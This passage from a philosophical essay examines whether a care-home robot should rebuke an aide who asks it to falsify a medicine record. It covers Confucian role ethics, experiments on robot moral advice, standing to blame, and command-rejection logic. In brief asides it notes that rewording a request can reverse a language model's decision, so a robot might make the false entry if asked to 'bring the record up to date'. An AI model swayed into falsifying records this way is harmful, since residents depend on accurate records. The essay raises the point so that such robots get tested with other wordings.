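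The criterion therefore has to require more than saying the right words. The robot should rebuke the aide because it has recognised what she is asking for, and it should not rebuke her if she sincerely believes that the round took place. It should be able to explain what is wrong with the request, and withdraw the rebuke if she has a good answer. Zhu and colleagues say that the robot needs a theory of mind (a model of what other people think and know) and empathy, which they understand as detecting and responding to signs of emotion. The robot should also follow the norm itself. If it scolds the aide but then makes the entry for the next person who asks, it has shown only that it can choose fitting words.

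Once we add these requirements, the rebuke hardly matters. Suppose a second robot makes the same judgements and refuses for the same reasons, but has no speaker or screen. It would be odd to call it less of a moral agent for lacking these. So the ability to rebuke is not necessary for moral agency, and the loudspeaker shows that it is not sufficient.

Rebuking could still be useful evidence of moral competence. An appropriate rebuke draws on the robot's norms, its perception of the situation and its beliefs about the other person, and an examiner can observe the result. This is probably the best reading of the claim that rebuking is "one criterion" among others. The examiner would learn as much from the robot's silences, since the loudspeaker would fail in those cases. Even a robot that passed might not deserve blame for its own acts, because the test doesn't measure whether it has feelings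 or whether its values are its own.

### Gunkel's friendly rebuke

David Gunkel thinks robot ethics needs to move away from this focus on the robot's inner properties. In *Shifting Perspectives* (2020), he welcomes the Confucian argument because it asks whether a robot contributes to a flourishing moral ecology, the web of relationships and exchanges through which people and robots strengthen or weaken shared norms. He says the argument gives the robot a "rhetorical agency" that depends on its role and its influence on people, not on its being an autonomous subject.

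Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh had already argued for what others call the relational turn, in which a being's moral status depends on its social relationships instead of on properties such as consciousness. John Danaher objected that this approach gives no clear guidance on how to treat anyone. Gunkel thinks Confucian ethics can help provide that guidance because it defines the purpose of relationships as the moral growth of the people in them. He warns against treating Confucian ethics as merely another version of a Western theory.

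The relational approach helps decide whether a robot should rebuke people, since that depends a good deal on the robot's role and effects. It is less helpful for deciding whether a robot can deserve blame. If a resident misses a dose, the family may want to know whether the robot was at fault, which they can't learn from an account of its place in the moral ecology.

Gunkel then offers a "rebuke" of his own, in the spirit of Confucian friendship. Zhu and colleagues had written that long-term interaction with people, which they said computer scientists would call "deep learning", might let robots develop "moral knowledge" that transfers to similar contexts. Gunkel is right that deep learning refers to neural networks with many layers between input and output, not to learning over a long time, and the mistake is easy to correct.

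He also objects that such a network does not acquire knowledge in the usual sense. It acquires weighted connections that use statistical patterns in its training data to turn inputs into suitable outputs. He adds that talk of transferable moral knowledge brings back the general principles that role ethics was meant to avoid.

This is less convincing. Gunkel praises the argument for looking at how a robot functions rather than what it is, but then cites what is inside the robot to deny that it has knowledge. By his own relational standard, whether colleagues can rely on the robot in a new situation seems more relevant. Transfer also doesn't require general principles. Mencius described how concern for one's family can extend to other people, and Zhu and colleagues had this "extension of love" in mind. If the care-home robot has learned not to falsify medicine records, we can check whether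 it also objects to a false report of a resident's fall. We can't assume it will, because rewording a request can substantially change a language model's decisions.

### Learning without feeling judged

In the Confucian account of moral growth, the heart of shame develops because people feel judged. But people often seem to learn well from machines because they feel less judged. In *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships*, Elder turns this into an objection to that account as well as to its use in robots. Her use of "robot" includes software that takes on a human role.

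Her first example comes from a news report about software that comments on students' essays. Students often took a teacher's criticism as a personal attack and revised very little. When they believed the comments came from an impersonal machine, they rewrote much more and treated the task as a game they could win. In her second example, a study by Leyzberg and colleagues, students learned a language with a physically present robot tutor. They made more mistakes early on but improved more over time. The researchers suggested that the students were more willing to make mistakes and ask for help in front of a robot. Elder also mentions that older people may prefer a robot's help with washing or using the toilet because it feels more dignified.

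In these cases the machine acts as a teacher or carer but doesn't seem to be a full person whose opinion matters. If people absorb standards better from such a machine, shame in front of others may hinder learning. That would undermine the fourth premise, since a rebuke is supposed to work by making the aide ashamed.

Elder considers the reply that shame plays a different part in moral learning than in learning to write or learning a language, but she sets it aside as ad hoc unless someone can defend it. One possible defence is that a student who writes a clumsy paragraph hasn't wronged anyone, so she loses nothing by feeling no shame. The aide, however, is putting residents at risk, and if she felt no discomfort when she realised this, she would seem to have missed something. This shows that shame is a fitting response to the aide's conduct, but not that making her feel it will improve her.

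Another reply is that the schools are at fault. If students trusted their teachers more, they might accept criticism without becoming defensive, as Confucians say they should. Elder sees some merit in this, but she points out that the software's corrections worked without any affectionate bond. The students presumably had stronger relationships with their teachers than with the software.

She also resists the idea that shame is simply good for East Asians and bad for Americans. The experiments that Zhu and colleagues build on had American participants, and Confucians never recommended shame in general. Bryan Van Norden, whom she cites, finds that in the *Analects* people should be ashamed of failing to live up to their words, but not of poor clothes or food.

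### Practising shame at a distance

Elder proposes that robots can help with shame because they are like cartoons of people. A smiley face is so simple that we just see a smile, while a nearly realistic face can seem creepy because we notice its small flaws. Similarly, a student may search a teacher's comment for signs of dislike, but a simple robot offers little to misread because it lacks a human critic's moods and history.

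This fits a Confucian idea of how shame should mature. According to Bongrae Seok, a morally mature person feels ashamed before an imagined observer who represents her own ideals, not whenever somebody disapproves of her. Elder suggests that a simplified robot is closer to this observer than an irritable colleague is. It could create what Michael Puett calls an "as-if" space, in which people step outside their usual habits and try out a different response. Elder distinguishes this from gamification, which replaces an activity's goals with points. The aide would still be thinking about honesty and safety, but with less fear of the person criticising her.

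The proposal is attractive, but the evidence for it is indirect. The essay software and the language tutor corrected students' mistakes without accusing them of wrongdoing, so the studies don't show how people respond to a machine that blames them. The essay study measured how much students rewrote, not how well. Elder also relies on the claim that people like robots better for issuing fitting rebukes, but in the Battleship experiment no rebuke made Pepper more likeable.

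The idea of reduced shame also contains a tension. If the robot is too much like a person, the aide may become defensive, and if it is too much like a machine, she may feel nothing. Elder says the useful range is narrow, which makes her account hard to refute, since almost any failure could mean that the robot was slightly too human or not human enough. She does propose testing it by having more and less realistic robots issue the same rebuke and comparing how people interpret it and what they do next.

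An as-if space also needs some separation from real life. That is possible in training, where a new aide could ask for a false entry in a practice copy of the record, hear the rebuke and discuss it. On a real shift, she has little room to play with different responses, because residents are waiting for their medicine and managers may read the transcript. Elder's argument may therefore support robot teachers that rebuke people more than it supports robot colleagues that do so.

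Designers would also get conflicting advice. Zhu and colleagues expect rebukes to work best within a long and affectionate relationship, but after five years of night shifts with a robot, the aide would no longer see it as a cartoon. If it rebuked her, she might well think it had turned against her.

### What role-based advice does

Researchers have tested one part of the Confucian programme by comparing messages about roles with messages about rules. If someone asks a robot for help cheating, it can reply that cheating is wrong, or that a good classmate wouldn't do that. Zhu and colleagues predicted that the reply about roles would prompt more reflection, because listeners have to work out for themselves which norm is at stake. But Williams and colleagues describe an early experiment, with preliminary results, in which talking about roles seemed to make the robot look more successful in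 its own role but to encourage mindfulness less than talking about rules did.

Kim, Wen and colleagues, in *Robots as Moral Advisors*, gave 199 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, a chance to cheat. Each person rolled a virtual die in private and reported the first number. A one earned 10 cents, each higher number up to five earned 20 cents more, and a six earned nothing. Before the roll, a Nao robot on video gave three of the four groups a sentence of advice. If everyone had reported honestly, about 16.7% of people would have fallen in each of the last two columns of the table.

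| Robot's advice | Participants | Reported a five (90 cents) | Reported a six (nothing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 35.3% | 9.8% |
| Rule: cheating is morally wrong | 53 | 37.7% | 5.7% |
| Identity: cheating will make you a cheater | 48 | 47.9% | 4.2% |
| Role: a good community member would not cheat at others' expense | 47 | 42.6% | 4.3% |

Too many people in every group reported a five, and no kind of advice worked better than no advice. The groups that heard about identity and roles appeared to do worse than the control group, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The test also made any effect of the advice somewhat harder to detect, because the robot had already told everyone, including the control group, that cheating would leave less money for the next participant. That is close to an appeal to their role in the community, so the extra sentence may have added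 little.

In a companion experiment, *Investigating Robot Moral Advice to Deter Cheating Behavior*, Kim, Wen and colleagues had either a robot or a human give the same kinds of advice on video. They report that role-based advice reduced cheating when a human gave it, but none of the advice did when the robot gave it. So the Confucian message may be effective only when a human delivers it. A human can plausibly speak as a member of a community of workers, but it is much less clear that a robot can.

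People may also trust a robot less on moral matters. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, returned to the coal mine dilemma, but with an assistant who only advised the repairman. On a scale from 0 to 7, participants' moral trust averaged 4.55 for a human assistant and 3.66 for a robot, although their trust in the two assistants' capability was about equal. These averages exclude the 38.9% of people in the robot groups who rejected a robot as a target of blame. If the aide thinks the robot is competent with records but has no moral insight, she is unlikely to treat its rebuke as she would a friend's.

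In the largest test, Kim, Wen and colleagues ran three studies with 1,693 participants and again found that a robot's moral advice didn't deter cheating, whether about rules, identity or roles. Introducing the robot as having moral capacities made no difference. People who perceived more moral capacity in the robot were more likely to cheat. Kim and colleagues explain this as reactance, the urge to resist someone who seems to be restricting one's freedom.

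The link is only a correlation, so something else may explain it. Still, it is awkward for Zhu and colleagues, who say their approach requires people to recognise robots as agents. They expected this recognition to make robots more persuasive, but here it was associated with more dishonesty.

Role-based advice did better in a laboratory study by Kim, Wen and colleagues (2023), in which students could give lottery tickets they had earned to a charity event for students at their own university. Students donated more after role-based advice from a robot than after rule-based advice. They shared a real community and dealt with the robot in person, which may have helped. However, a student who keeps her tickets hasn't violated a norm, so the result is about encouraging generosity, not stopping wrongdoing.

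### When reflection or practice follows

In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication*, Wen, Kim and colleagues ran four experiments with 316 people in total, using the word-counting task described earlier. Between the two rounds of counting, the robot told one group that accepting payment obliged them to provide good data, told another that a good research participant provides good data, and gave a third no moral message. The experiments differed in when participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to doing paid work well.

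The message about obligation never worked better than the role-based one, although Wen and colleagues expected it to in such a short encounter. The role-based message improved accuracy in one experiment, where people answered the questionnaire between hearing the robot and doing the second task. The data were about 18 times as likely if the role-based message had a different effect from no message than if it had the same effect. In another experiment, people who did the second task straight after the role-based message came to view careful work more favourably, though the evidence for this was modest.

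Confucians hold that people grow morally by observing others, reflecting and practising. Wen and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire gave people a chance to reflect and the second task a chance to practise, and that role-based language needs one or the other to work. This is a reasonable guess, but they made it after seeing the results. Of the 16 main comparisons across the four experiments, only the two they were explaining favoured any effect. The questionnaire also came between the message and the second task in the first experiment, where accuracy did not clearly improve. They say those participants may have been working carefully from the beginning because they had already answered the questionnaire once at the start.

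In the earlier counting experiment, writing about the reminder seemed to help whichever of the two reasons the robot gave. So the benefit may come from stopping to think, and the Confucian wording may add little.

Wen and colleagues also worry that companies could use persuasive robots to make people overwork. Role-based language seems particularly open to this, because an employer can decide what a good worker does. If the care-home robot tells the aide that a good aide wouldn't leave her colleagues short-staffed, it might be preventing neglect or pressuring her to work an unpaid shift. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams argue for robots that combine roles with general norms. A norm against exploiting people could then limit what an employer can write into a role.

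### Whether anyone becomes a better person

Of these experiments, only the early one that Williams and colleagues describe included rebukes. It compared language about roles with language about norms, using rebukes alongside questions and refusals, so it wasn't designed to show what blame adds. In the others, the robots gave advice or reminders before anyone had done or asked for anything wrong. Nobody seems to have measured whether a robot's moral language produces lasting moral development. In the cheating studies, the die roll came soon after the advice, and Wen and colleagues describe their own experiments as brief interactions. Tossell et al. (2025) report that even brief encounters with robots can alter people's moral decisions, but this doesn't show a lasting change in character. In one study they cite, people who worked with an industrial robot were more likely to endorse an outcome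 that served the greater good.

Defenders of the Confucian argument can fairly say that a single session is a poor test of it. Confucius compared self-cultivation to building a mountain one basket of earth at a time, and nobody in these experiments had a long relationship with the robot. An unfamiliar robot on video failed to prevent cheating, but that is little evidence about what a trusted companion would do. It also means there is currently no direct evidence for the central claim that rebukes from such a companion would improve people.

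Elder suggests comparing robots that people know well with unfamiliar ones, and checking whether what people learn carries over to their dealings with other people. The hardest test would be to take the robot away, since the heart of shame is meant to lead people to blame themselves. In some care homes, the robot could rebuke staff who asked for false entries, while in others it would only refuse and state the norm. After six months, the researchers would switch off the robots' replies and count the false entries, as well as the missed rounds that staff reported voluntarily. If the rebuked staff went back to their old habits, the robot would only have been policing them.

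## Whether a robot has the standing to blame anyone

Suppose the aide knows that the entry would be false, and the robot rebukes her in words no harsher than she deserves. Without denying that she did wrong, she could still ask, "Who are you to tell me that?" Her objection would be that the robot isn't in a position to blame her. She doubts that it is "blamerworthy," a word the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman.

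Yaure (2025), in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, examines the three conditions that philosophers most often place on standing. According to these, blame is inappropriate if:

- the blamer has no stake in the wrong (the business condition)
- the blamer has shown the same kind of fault and has not made adequate efforts to correct it (the non-hypocrisy condition)
- the blamer is complicit in the wrong and has not made adequate efforts to put that right (the non-complicity condition).

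Philosophers disagree about how much these conditions matter. The standard account, as Macalester Bell calls it, holds that blame is inappropriate whenever the blamer lacks standing, even if the blame is accurate. Bell rejects this account. A friend who reproaches me for giving up exercise may be overbearing, but her reproach may still be appropriate because she cares about my health. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller take a middle position, on which a lack of standing counts heavily against blaming someone but other considerations can outweigh it.

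### The conditions in the care home

These philosophers are all writing about people, but the care-home cases that follow apply their conditions to robots.

According to Yaure, someone has a stake in a wrong if it affected her or anyone she has a commitment to or a relationship with. His example of a meddler is a man who declares from his porch that one of his married neighbours is at fault for not taking out the trash. A missed dose can't hurt the care-home robot. But the home has given it the job of keeping the record for the residents' sake, which resembles a commitment to them, and the aide has asked it to make the false entry itself, so the request seems to be its business. The robot would be meddling if it rebuked her for something it overheard her say to her husband on the phone.

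Even a blamer with a stake may have to defer to the victim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maura Priest thinks that once a victim has forgiven a wrongdoer, others may no longer blame that person on the victim's behalf, though a more detached kind of blame could still be appropriate. If a resident has forgiven the aide for a late dose, the robot shouldn't keep reproaching the aide on the resident's behalf.

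Suppose the robot made a similar false entry for another aide on Monday. Whether this makes it a hypocrite depends on what is wrong with hypocrisy. R. Jay Wallace argues that we all have an interest in avoiding other people's disapproval, and that hypocrites treat their own interest as more important than everyone else's. If disapproval cannot hurt the robot, it has no such interest to favour. Fritz and Miller object instead to an unfair disposition to blame others but not oneself. A robot could easily have that disposition, because its designers might have it check the staff's conduct for violations but never its own. However, Fritz and Miller say the disposition is wrong because it goes against the equality of persons, and it's unclear how this applies to a robot, which may not be a person.

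The non-hypocrisy condition makes an exception for blamers who have tried to correct their fault. If a robot violates a norm on Monday and engineers repair it on Tuesday, the fault is gone, although the robot made no effort to correct it. It would be odd to hold Monday's violation against the robot on Wednesday. With a machine, we seem to care mainly about whether it now follows the norm.

Another robot might have no false entries in its history only because nobody has asked it for one in the right words. Rewording a request can reverse a language model's decision, so the robot might have complied if the aide had asked it to "bring the record up to date". Many philosophers think that people lack standing to blame others for what they would have done themselves in the same circumstances. Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, disagrees and argues that a blamer loses her standing only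 through ordinary hypocrisy. If Isserow is right, the robot may still rebuke the aide, though the managers have good reason to test it with other wordings.

Yaure's example of complicity is a bank robbery in which the robber shoots a teller and the getaway driver calls the shooting despicable. The robber replies that the driver is just as involved. The care-home robot could be in a similar position if it also drew up the rota and assigned the aide two floors to cover alone. It would then be partly responsible for the skipped round, at least causally, but not for her request to falsify the record.

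Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, points out that even hypocritical blame can seem better than silence, which gives a robot with a bad history a reason to say something. But the robot could also refuse and state the norm, neither of which requires standing to blame.

### Standing as evidence

Yaure argues that the three conditions matter because they help us judge whether blame is accurate and proportionate. He doesn't think standing is a special status that blamers have or lack. Blame is accurate if the act was wrong and the blamer correctly identifies the person who did it and is responsible for it. It is proportionate if the blamer recognises who was harmed, demands an apology or amends that reflect the severity of the wrong, and takes account of circumstances that make the wrong more or less serious.

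These things are often hard to judge directly, but it can be easy to see that someone is a meddler or a hypocrite. The man on the porch probably doesn't know how his neighbours divide their chores, so his blame may well be inaccurate. In another of Yaure's examples, a man who habitually berates waiters without remorse condemns a friend for doing it once, treating the smaller wrong as if it were the greater. If the getaway driver admits her own share of the guilt as well as the robber's, it would be out of place to tell her that she is just as deeply involved, because she has already said so.

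If Yaure is right, a robot can blame someone appropriately without any special status, as long as its judgement is accurate and its demand is proportionate. It could also admit its own mistake, as the driver does, by saying, "I gave you two floors tonight, and that was a mistake. But this entry would still be false." A robot might be better than people at comparing tonight's violation with others, including its own. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) lists consistency checks among the moral reasoning that AI can carry out without subjective experience.

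But the three conditions are worse evidence about robots than about people. A person with a stake in a situation usually knows a lot about it. The robot has a stake because the managers gave it a job, and it may not know that the staff regularly cover for one another. Its managers would learn more by checking how many of its past rebukes were accurate than by asking whether it has standing.

Yaure also thinks that a challenge to someone's standing should start a conversation in which either person may change their mind. If the aide says, "You did this for Tom on Monday," the robot should look up Monday's entry and either admit the inconsistency or explain the difference. If it can only repeat its rebuke, she can't find out which of them has misjudged the request.

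Yaure's argument depends on the claim that we have no clear intuition that a lack of standing makes accurate and proportionate blame inappropriate. He supports this with the case of a careless driver who, as a passenger, tells a friend off for taking a corner dangerously fast. The example is convincing, but perhaps because the passenger's own life is at risk. Many people would still feel that the man who berates waiters has no right to criticise his friend, even if he judged the severity of the outburst perfectly. Yaure says that his arguments strongly motivate his conclusion rather than prove it.

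### The argument from reciprocity

Hypocrites could appropriately blame others if they had behaved better, and meddlers could if they had a stake in the matter. But a sceptic can say that a robot isn't eligible to blame anyone in the first place. The sceptic can base this objection on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's work on accountability.

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, imagines someone standing on your foot. You could get him to move out of sympathy by showing that you are in pain, perhaps just by whimpering. Or you could demand that he move, which gives him what Darwall calls a second-personal reason. This reason exists only because you have the authority to make the demand and he is answerable to you. In the 3:16 AM interview *from the second person*, Darwall says that when we blame someone, we implicitly make a demand of this kind and assume the authority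 to hold that person accountable.

Darwall allows for differences in rank. A sergeant can order a private to do ten push-ups, and the private can't give her orders. But if she blames him for disobeying, she has to assume he can see for himself that he is to blame, and so can hold himself accountable. Otherwise she would only be threatening him. Darwall concludes that anyone who makes a demand of another person presupposes that they share a basic authority to make demands of each other, because they are capable of mutual accountability.

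The argument against robots adds a premise of its own to Darwall's two:

1. Someone who blames another person makes a demand of her and claims the authority to hold her accountable.
2. Nobody has this authority without being accountable to others in turn.
3. Nobody can hold a robot accountable.
4. So a robot that blames someone claims an authority that it doesn't have.

Darwall says more about what a blamer must assume about the person blamed than about what the blamer must be like. The aide can plainly hold herself accountable, so the robot's assumption about her would be correct. A defender of the second premise could say that our authority to blame comes from belonging to a community whose members all answer to one another. A robot that could demand explanations but never owed any would have a privilege no human member has.

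The third premise is no more secure than the claim that machines cannot deserve blame. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* argues for the objective attitude, which would support that claim. Antill's defence of some reactive attitudes towards machines counts somewhat against it.

Even if the argument is sound, it implies only that the aide doesn't have to justify herself to the robot or apologise to it. She still has every reason she had before not to falsify the record, and the residents and the night nurse can demand an honest one whether or not the robot can. Similarly, if a parrot squawked "Get off her foot!" at the man in Darwall's example, he would still owe it to the woman to move, even though he would owe the parrot nothing.

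### Speaking for the home

One reply is that the robot doesn't need authority of its own because it speaks for the care home. Darwall allows authority to pass in this way. He says courts punish people in the name of the moral community and inherit their authority from it. Courtenage (2023) says in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that philosophers generally regard companies and other collectives as moral agents that can be responsible for what they do. If the home is blaming the aide through the robot, she can complain to the managers and they owe her an answer, so she and the home can hold each other accountable.

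This is a good reply, but it makes the robot's standing depend on the home's. If the managers knowingly left one aide to cover two floors, they are complicit in the skipped round, and their complicity also undermines the standing of a robot that rebukes her on their behalf. The rebuke may also sound more like a disciplinary warning, which worried some participants in the research on severity.

It may also be unclear whether the home is blaming her. The managers may be asleep when the robot speaks and know nothing about the request, but they could still have a policy of treating false entries as a serious fault, which the robot could be applying. We can reasonably call the rebuke the home's if the managers are prepared to stand by it in the morning, but not if they would say, "That's just what the robot does."

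### Reporting a norm

A robot could avoid the problem of authority by stating the norm without demanding anything. Darwall imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on people's feet but denies that anyone has the authority to demand this of him or hold him accountable for it. The example shows that one can recognise a norm, and presumably tell others about it, without claiming authority over them. A robot could also give advice, which doesn't require authority either.

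But a robot that did this would only be correcting the aide, not blaming them, so this reply doesn't seem to show that a robot has the standing to blame.

The robot could say something stronger, though: "If I enter this, you will be at fault, and the night nurse will be entitled to an explanation." This is a blame-laden rebuke because it tells the aide that she is doing wrong and is to blame for it, but the robot leaves it to the nurse to demand the explanation. Someone who accepts Darwall's account of blame might object that the robot isn't blaming the aide, only describing the nurse's right to do so. That may be true, but the aide has still been told that she is at fault and owes the nurse an explanation.

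### Artificial reactive attitudes

A more ambitious reply is that robots could have reactive attitudes of their own. Most scholars have approached the moral agency of AI through consciousness and intentionality, or functional substitutes for them. *Artificial Reactive Attitudes* (An, 2026), listed on PhilPeople, argues for exploring it through the reactive attitudes as well.

The obvious objection is that a robot feels nothing and so cannot resent anything. Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects this kind of argument and holds that machines with artificial general intelligence could have emotions. He does not claim to have shown this decisively, only that the argument from a lack of feelings needs critical examination. Some defenders of emotional theories of blame could partly agree with him by saying that a person can be in an emotional state without feeling anything at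 the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this claim plausible but controversial.

Suppose that engineers gave the care-home robot a state that did much of what resentment does in people. When somebody knowingly put a resident at risk, the state would make the robot trust that person less and ask for an explanation. A good explanation or a sincere apology would end the state. A robot in this state would have something to express when it rebuked the aide. *A critique of the 'as–if' approach to machine ethics* (2021) argues that reproducing the effects of ethical decision-making is not enough for even a functional kind of morality. A similar objection might apply to a robot that reproduced only the effects of resentment.

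Artificial resentment would not answer the argument from reciprocity, because a toddler can be furious with her brother long before anyone can hold her accountable for how she treats him. The robot would need something that works like guilt, since Darwall regards feeling guilty as part of holding oneself responsible. People naturally express guilt by admitting fault, apologising and making amends, and by doing so they accept that the other person may hold them to account. A robot could admit a false entry, correct the record and warn the nurse. It could not pay a resident's hospital bill, so the home would still have to make some of the amends.

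### Whether an unfelt rebuke is deceptive

If the robot feels nothing and holds nothing against the aide, its rebuke might seem insincere. Whether the rebuke misleads her depends on what she can reasonably think it expresses.

When a car park plays a recorded warning that tampering with the meters is an offence, nobody thinks the voice is angry. A referee's whistle is more personal, because it picks out one player for one foul. But the player has no reason to think the referee resents him, and it is a foul either way. A friend who reproaches him is telling him what she thinks of him. If she says "I can't believe you did that" and doesn't mind, she has misled him about their friendship.

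The robot's rebuke can be honest if it keeps to claims about the aide and the entry. "You are asking me to falsify a record. That is wrong, and you know it" could be true even if the robot feels nothing. "I'm disappointed in you" is a claim about the robot, and it is false if the robot feels no disappointment. A hurt tone of voice could mislead the aide in the same way, even if the words were true. *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?*, which discusses emotional AI in the care of elderly and chronically ill people, argues that such systems can at best simulate emotional interaction. If that is right, designers should leave out the hurt tone. If the robot does mislead the aide, the people who chose its voice and wording are responsible.

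The comparison with a referee is imperfect because players have agreed to play and know what a whistle means. The aide may have had no say in whether the home bought a robot, and she may not know what its rebukes express unless the managers tell her. If the home also presents the robot as a friend to the staff, she has more reason to take its rebuke as a friend's reproach.

On some accounts of blame, a robot could be sincere in a fuller sense. George Sher holds that to blame someone is to believe that she acted badly and to desire, out of a commitment to morality, that she had not. He thinks this belief and desire explain why blamers tend to get angry and rebuke people, but he doesn't think blame requires anger. A robot that wanted the residents to be safe for their own sake might come close to this standard, if machines can have desires. But the standard may be too low. Angela Smith objects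 that a mother could have this belief and desire about her son's crime without blaming him.

### Who answers for a mistaken rebuke

Suppose the aide did complete the round, but a scanner failed and the robot found no trace of it. In front of a resident's daughter, the robot accuses the aide of falsifying the record. Darwall says that people injured by others have a special authority to claim compensation or to forgive. It seems reasonable to extend this to an unjust accusation, so somebody owes the aide an apology.

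The robot can apologise and tell the daughter about the scanner. That would help restore the aide's reputation, which may be what she cares about most. But if nobody can hold the robot accountable, its apology doesn't mean that anyone has taken responsibility. The managers let it accuse people on the evidence of a single scanner, and the manufacturer may have known that the scanners sometimes fail. Stuart and Kneer expect corporations to want to shift responsibility onto machines, and a manager could easily tell the aide that "the robot got it wrong" and do nothing more. A home that uses a robot to speak for it should take responsibility for the robot's mistakes. It should name a person who will hear the aide's complaint, remove the accusation from any record and apologise to her.

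*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) gives some reason to think that people would still blame the makers. In its studies of harm caused by algorithms, participants who blamed the AI system also blamed its developers more. This seems to conflict with Meier and colleagues' finding that blame trades off between agents. The two findings may be compatible, because some people may blame everyone more than others do, while each person still divides the blame among the possible targets. Neither finding is about mistaken rebukes, and the aide would have to know who made the decisions before she could blame them.

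A rebuke can also be mistaken because it enforces a bad norm. Nearly everyone in the home would accept a norm against inventing doses. But the managers could also instruct the robot to rebuke aides who discuss their pay, and it would do so with the same apparent authority. On Darwall's view, people have genuine authority over others only if they can justify that authority to them. The managers could justify the norm about doses to any aide, but probably not the one about pay.

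The robot could help by making clear whose norm it is applying. It could say "The managers have asked staff not to discuss pay here" without adding that the aide is at fault. It would then rebuke staff only for breaking norms they could reasonably be expected to accept. If the managers alone decide which norms those are, an aide who asks the robot "Who are you to tell me that?" may be questioning the managers' standing rather than the robot's. The managers would have a better answer if staff and residents had helped to choose the norms and could have them changed.

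## What a robot must work out before it rebukes

A robot with good norms and the home's backing can still accuse the wrong person. When an aide tells it, "Enter the medicine round as done," it has to work out what she means, whether it may comply, whether she is at fault for asking, and how strongly to say so before it replies. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately. In 2021, Briggs and colleagues wrote that existing methods still did not reliably assess blame, intention or causation.

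### From a broken norm to blame

Malle and colleagues' path model describes how people arrive at blame. Someone who notices an event asks whether it violated a norm, whether a person caused it, and whether that person did so intentionally. If the person acted intentionally, the amount of blame depends on how well their reasons justify the act. If not, they are to blame only if they should and could have prevented the event.

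The table applies the model to the aide's request twice. In the right-hand column, the only changed fact is that a colleague skipped the round but told her he had done it.

| Question | She skipped the round | A colleague skipped it and lied to her |
|---|---|---|
| Does the request violate a norm? | Yes, the entry would be false | Yes, the entry would be false |
| Did she cause the violation? | Yes, she made the request | Yes, she made the request |
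| Did she mean to ask for a false entry? | Yes | No |
| Did she have a good reason? | No, she wants to avoid a reprimand | Does not arise |
| Should she have prevented it? | Does not arise | Yes, staff should request only true entries |
| Could she have prevented it? | Does not arise | No, she had no reason to doubt him |
| Blame | High | None |

If the unopened medicine packets were on a trolley beside her, she could have checked, and she would again bear some of the blame. The robot hears the same words and sees the same record in both cases, which differ because of a conversation in a corridor that the robot may not have heard.

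The robot must also judge the aide's request for a false entry separately from the round she skipped. If she was covering two floors alone, she may have been unable to finish the round, which would excuse her for skipping it but not for asking for the false entry. A robot that treats the two as one offense will accuse her of neglect as well as dishonesty.

In the path model, people settle each question once the answer seems probable enough. A robot's small doubts about each answer add up. Suppose it is 90% sure of each of the first four answers in the middle column, taking the earlier answers as given. The chance that all four are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so about a third of such rebukes would be mistaken. Briggs and colleagues recommend that an uncertain robot soften its reply, look for more evidence or ask. "Who did the round?" would be a good question here, since it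 doesn't suggest that the robot is about to make the entry.

There is some evidence that people reason in this order. In experiments by Guglielmo and Malle, participants who read about a violation and could ask for more information mainly wanted to know its cause, then whether it was intentional, then the reasons for it. Their priorities were the same when they had only two seconds to accept or decline each piece of information. However, the only tests of the complete model that Malle and colleagues report come from their own laboratory, and other psychologists dispute the model. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, proposes that people evaluate a harmful event spontaneously and then review the evidence in a way that favours blame. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, point to possible exceptions to standard models of blame.

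Malle and colleagues' partial answer is that people sometimes settle one of the questions in advance. Those who regard rape as a sexual act rather than an act of violence, for example, think the victim did more to cause it. A robot could learn to do this too. If one aide has asked for three false entries, it might treat her fourth request as dishonest before checking.

So the path model may work better as a guide for robots than as a description of people. A designer could make a robot work through every question each time, whereas a robot that learned from people's actual judgements would probably pick up their bias. A robot would also need to revisit its answers. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that blame may be a repeated, two-way process that depends on imagining how things could have gone differently.

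### Deciding whether to obey

Refusing takes much less than this. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, describe a program that decides whether to carry out a command without judging the person who gave it. The robot accepts the command only if all of these conditions hold:

- **Knowledge:** it knows how to do the task.
- **Capacity:** it is physically able to do it.
- **Goal priority and timing:** it can do it now.
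- **Social role and obligation:** its role obliges it to do this for this person.
- **Normative permissibility:** doing it would violate no norm.

The program combines obligation and permissibility in one rule:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is what the person wants done. Under the rule, the robot adopts φ as a goal if it has an obligation to do φ and no permission to leave φ undone. A supervisor's wishes create an obligation, except for tasks that only an administrator may order. If φ might harm anyone, the robot has permission to leave it undone. In the care home, the aide's request creates an obligation, but a false entry might harm a resident, so the robot doesn't adopt the goal.

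Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated the program on a Nao robot near the edge of a desk. When a man told it to walk forward, it replied that there was no support ahead. He repeated the order, and it objected that walking forward was unsafe. He then promised to catch it, and it walked.

The robot in the demonstration changes its decision for a relevant reason, but it also believes whatever it is told. If the aide promised to give out the medicines before anyone read the record, a robot that treated her promise like the man's would make the entry. The order of the checks also matters, because the program checks whether the robot knows how to do a task before checking whether the task is allowed. A robot that couldn't edit old entries would therefore say "Sorry, I do not know how to do that" and never mention the residents. Briggs and Scheutz wrote the explanations by hand and left systematic testing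 for later.

A robot can also make mistakes about roles. In an example from Briggs and colleagues, a care home resident asks a robot to help in her room, and it goes, although it was supposed to stay available in the common area. She did nothing wrong by asking. The robot misjudged what its duties allow, and rebuking her would make the mistake worse.

### Requests with more than one meaning

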